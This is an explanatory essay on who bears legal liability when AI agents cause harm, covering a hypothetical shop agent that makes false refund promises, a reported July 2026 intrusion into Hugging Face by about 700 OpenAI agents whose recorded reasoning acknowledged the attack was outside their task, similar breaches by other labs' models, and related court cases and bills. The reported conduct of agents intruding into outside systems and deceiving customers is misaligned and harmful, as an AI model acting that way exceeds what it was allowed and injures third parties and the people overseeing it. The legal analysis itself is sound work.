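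Under the direct liability model, the machine itself is guilty if it performs the act and has the knowledge or intention that the offence requires. Hallevy compares deleting it to a death sentence, and putting it out of use for a fixed period to imprisonment. Gervais and Nay reject this because criminal punishment presupposes someone who can be blamed in a morally meaningful way, and the burden would fall on the developer or deployer anyway. The model also depends on treating mens rea as only knowledge and intention, which would mean that Breyer's lion could be guilty of murder.

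#### A general goal and a known risk

A designer who told her program only to stay solvent and grow did not necessarily intend any fraud. Gervais and Nay suggest looking at her decision to release the program instead of at each false promise. If she knew of a substantial and unjustified risk that it would cheat and released it anyway, she was reckless. They argue that designers will find it harder to deny that they knew of the risk as researchers publish more evidence about AI agents.

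If the designer never read the research, this argument shows at most that she was negligent. Even if she was reckless, she is criminally liable only if recklessness is enough for a particular offence. The Model Penal Code's offence of recklessly endangering another person covers only the danger of death or serious injury. Fraud generally requires more than recklessness, though some American courts accept reckless indifference to the truth as evidence of an intent to defraud.

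The three designers who released identical programs would therefore be in different legal positions. The table is based on the English law of fraud, on the assumption that each designer runs their own shop.

| Designer | Guilty of fraud? | Liable to the customers? |
|---|---|---|
| Anna, who never thought about refunds | No, because she did not know that the promises were false | Yes, under their contracts |
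| Ben, who saw false promises in his tests | Possibly. He knew that more would follow, but the prosecution must also prove that he was dishonest and meant to gain by them or expose customers to loss | Yes, under their contracts, and perhaps for deceit |
| Carla, who chose the program because it cheats | Yes, if the prosecution can prove why she chose it | Yes for deceit, and a court may be able to reach her through the company with no members |

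English consumer law would cover part of the remaining gap. A trader can commit an offence by misleading consumers even if nobody intended to mislead them, but has a defence if it took all reasonable precautions. Anna, who took none, could be guilty of this lesser offence.

### Hacking without a human hacker

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by about 700 of OpenAI's agents raises the same difficulty about intention on a much larger scale. The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), applies to people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. It also lets victims sue if they have lost at least $5,000. According to law firms cited by the Indian Express, no court has yet considered how to determine intent when an AI program carries out the intrusion.

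The CFAA claim would probably fail if a court considered only what people at OpenAI intended, because they meant to keep the agents isolated. The court could also consider the agents' aims, using their recorded reasoning, in which they often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task. It would then have to attribute those aims to OpenAI, as courts attribute an employee's intentions to a company, although the agents were not employees. Proving that OpenAI was reckless would not be enough, because the CFAA punishes people who recklessly damage a computer only if they accessed it intentionally.

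Negligence is therefore the more promising claim. The Indian Express notes that repeated incidents make it easier to argue that an intrusion was foreseeable, and there have been several. Anthropic has said that its Claude models breached three companies' systems, and Meta has said that one of its models hacked another company during a test. The developers will probably reply that they took reasonable precautions. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, has said that he does not plan to sue.

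Others have sued OpenAI. Dickinson Wright describes two cases:

- Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology, a non-profit, is suing under California's own computer-access law and its law against unfair competition. OpenAI is contesting the case and points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development work and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.
- Florida's attorney general is suing both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. He wants a court to stop the company developing new models without safeguards that a third party has approved.

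Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on 1 October 2026. According to Dickinson Wright, it could expose both the builders of AI agents and the businesses that run them to civil and criminal liability when the agents hack something. It had not become law by 9 November. Senator Mark Warner's AI AGENT Act, introduced in July, is a separate bill (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Its full title refers to access, gatekeepers and non-discriminatory transfer, not to liability.

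#### What *Amazon v. Perplexity* decided

On 4 August 2026, the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided a different question about the CFAA. Perplexity makes a web browser with an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon for its users. Amazon objected, and a lower court temporarily barred the assistant from the site. The Ninth Circuit lifted the ban because Amazon was unlikely to win. It described the assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*) and held that the users, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers through their own machines.

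The judges also worried that, under Amazon's theory, ordinary users could be committing a crime by asking an assistant to do their shopping. American courts read unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favour, which gave the judges another reason to reject the theory.

The ruling is narrow. It concerns a temporary order, so the case continues, and the judges limited their conclusion to the meaning of "access" and the evidence before them. They left open whether Perplexity might be liable for its assistant's actions on other grounds, such as tort, and said Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. The legal scholar Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's account, suggests that a provider that does more to help its users could itself count in law as accessing the site, though nobody yet knows how much help that would take.

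The decision does not protect OpenAI as it protected Perplexity, whose user had asked the assistant to go to Amazon. Nobody outside OpenAI had set the agents to work, so if they were tools, OpenAI was using them. This would help a claimant show that OpenAI accessed Hugging Face's computers, but not that it did so intentionally. People who use a tool normally decide what to use it on, and OpenAI had tried to keep these agents away from all outside systems.

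Calling the agent a tool mostly helps the refund customers, because a shop owner who uses a tool to make promises has made them herself.

### Dividing liability between several people

If the shop runs on somebody else's language model, the customers may have claims against several people at once. Martin Hilbert, a professor of communication at the University of California, Davis, has proposed a way to divide responsibility among them in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. The Brighter Side of News' *New legal framework determines who’s to blame for a rogue AI* describes five layers of human choice:

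1. the objective that the system should pursue;
2. its training, including the choice of data and feedback;
3. its deployment, including its permissions and safeguards;
4. the user's instructions;
5. monitoring and repair once it is in use.

At each layer, Hilbert asks who made the decision, whether it caused foreseeable harm, and how the law should divide responsibility for that harm. He does not expect this to produce exact percentages.

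In the original refund case, the designer made nearly all of these choices, so the layers add little. They are more useful when a shopkeeper uses another company's model. The company trained the model, while the shopkeeper told it to maximise his bank balance and gave it control of refunds. If he ignored hundreds of complaints, he is also responsible at the fifth layer. Responsibility at the first layer is less clear, because the company gave the model one objective in training and the shopkeeper gave it another. A court would have to decide which objective explains the false promises.

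Hilbert identifies four practical difficulties: several companies may have contributed to one harm, evidence may be hidden inside the system, later changes may alter its behaviour, and lawsuits are slow. For shared harms he draws on Superfund, the American law on cleaning up hazardous waste, which can sometimes make one polluter pay the whole bill. A similar rule would let a customer collect her 40 pounds from either the shopkeeper or the model company and leave them to settle how to split the cost. That seems fair if both knew about the false promises, but harsh on a company that contributed very little.

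To address the problem of hidden evidence, he suggests presuming that a company was careless when foreseeable harm occurs, unless it can show that it took adequate care. This would partly correct the incentive that now favours Anna over Ben, because a developer with no test results would find it hard to rebut the presumption. Ben's results would not help him rebut it either, since they show that he knew about the risk.

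### Contracts that move the loss

Companies can try to shift legal liability by contract. Dickinson Wright reports that one major AI provider's updated commercial terms make business customers "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes. A shopkeeper who accepts such terms may have to bear the whole loss from the AI's false promises, even when the model's training made those promises more likely.

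The terms bind only the people who agree to them. The cheated customers have no contract with the provider, so they can still sue it if they overcome the usual obstacles to recovering lost money. But if the shopkeeper has also agreed to indemnify the provider, he must reimburse it for anything it pays them.

The trader cannot pass the loss on to his customers so easily. In England, he cannot use small print to take away a consumer's legal right to reject faulty goods and get her money back. A notice saying that the shop is not responsible for what its assistant says would not change that.

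The AI LEAD Act would make a provider's contract terms unenforceable if they waived a shopkeeper's rights or unreasonably limited the provider's liability for harm that its system caused. Without such a rule, the loss may fall on whoever has the least bargaining power. A large retailer can negotiate better terms or buy a different model, but a man with one online shop will probably accept the terms he is given. He may not have the 8,000 pounds when 200 customers ask for their money.
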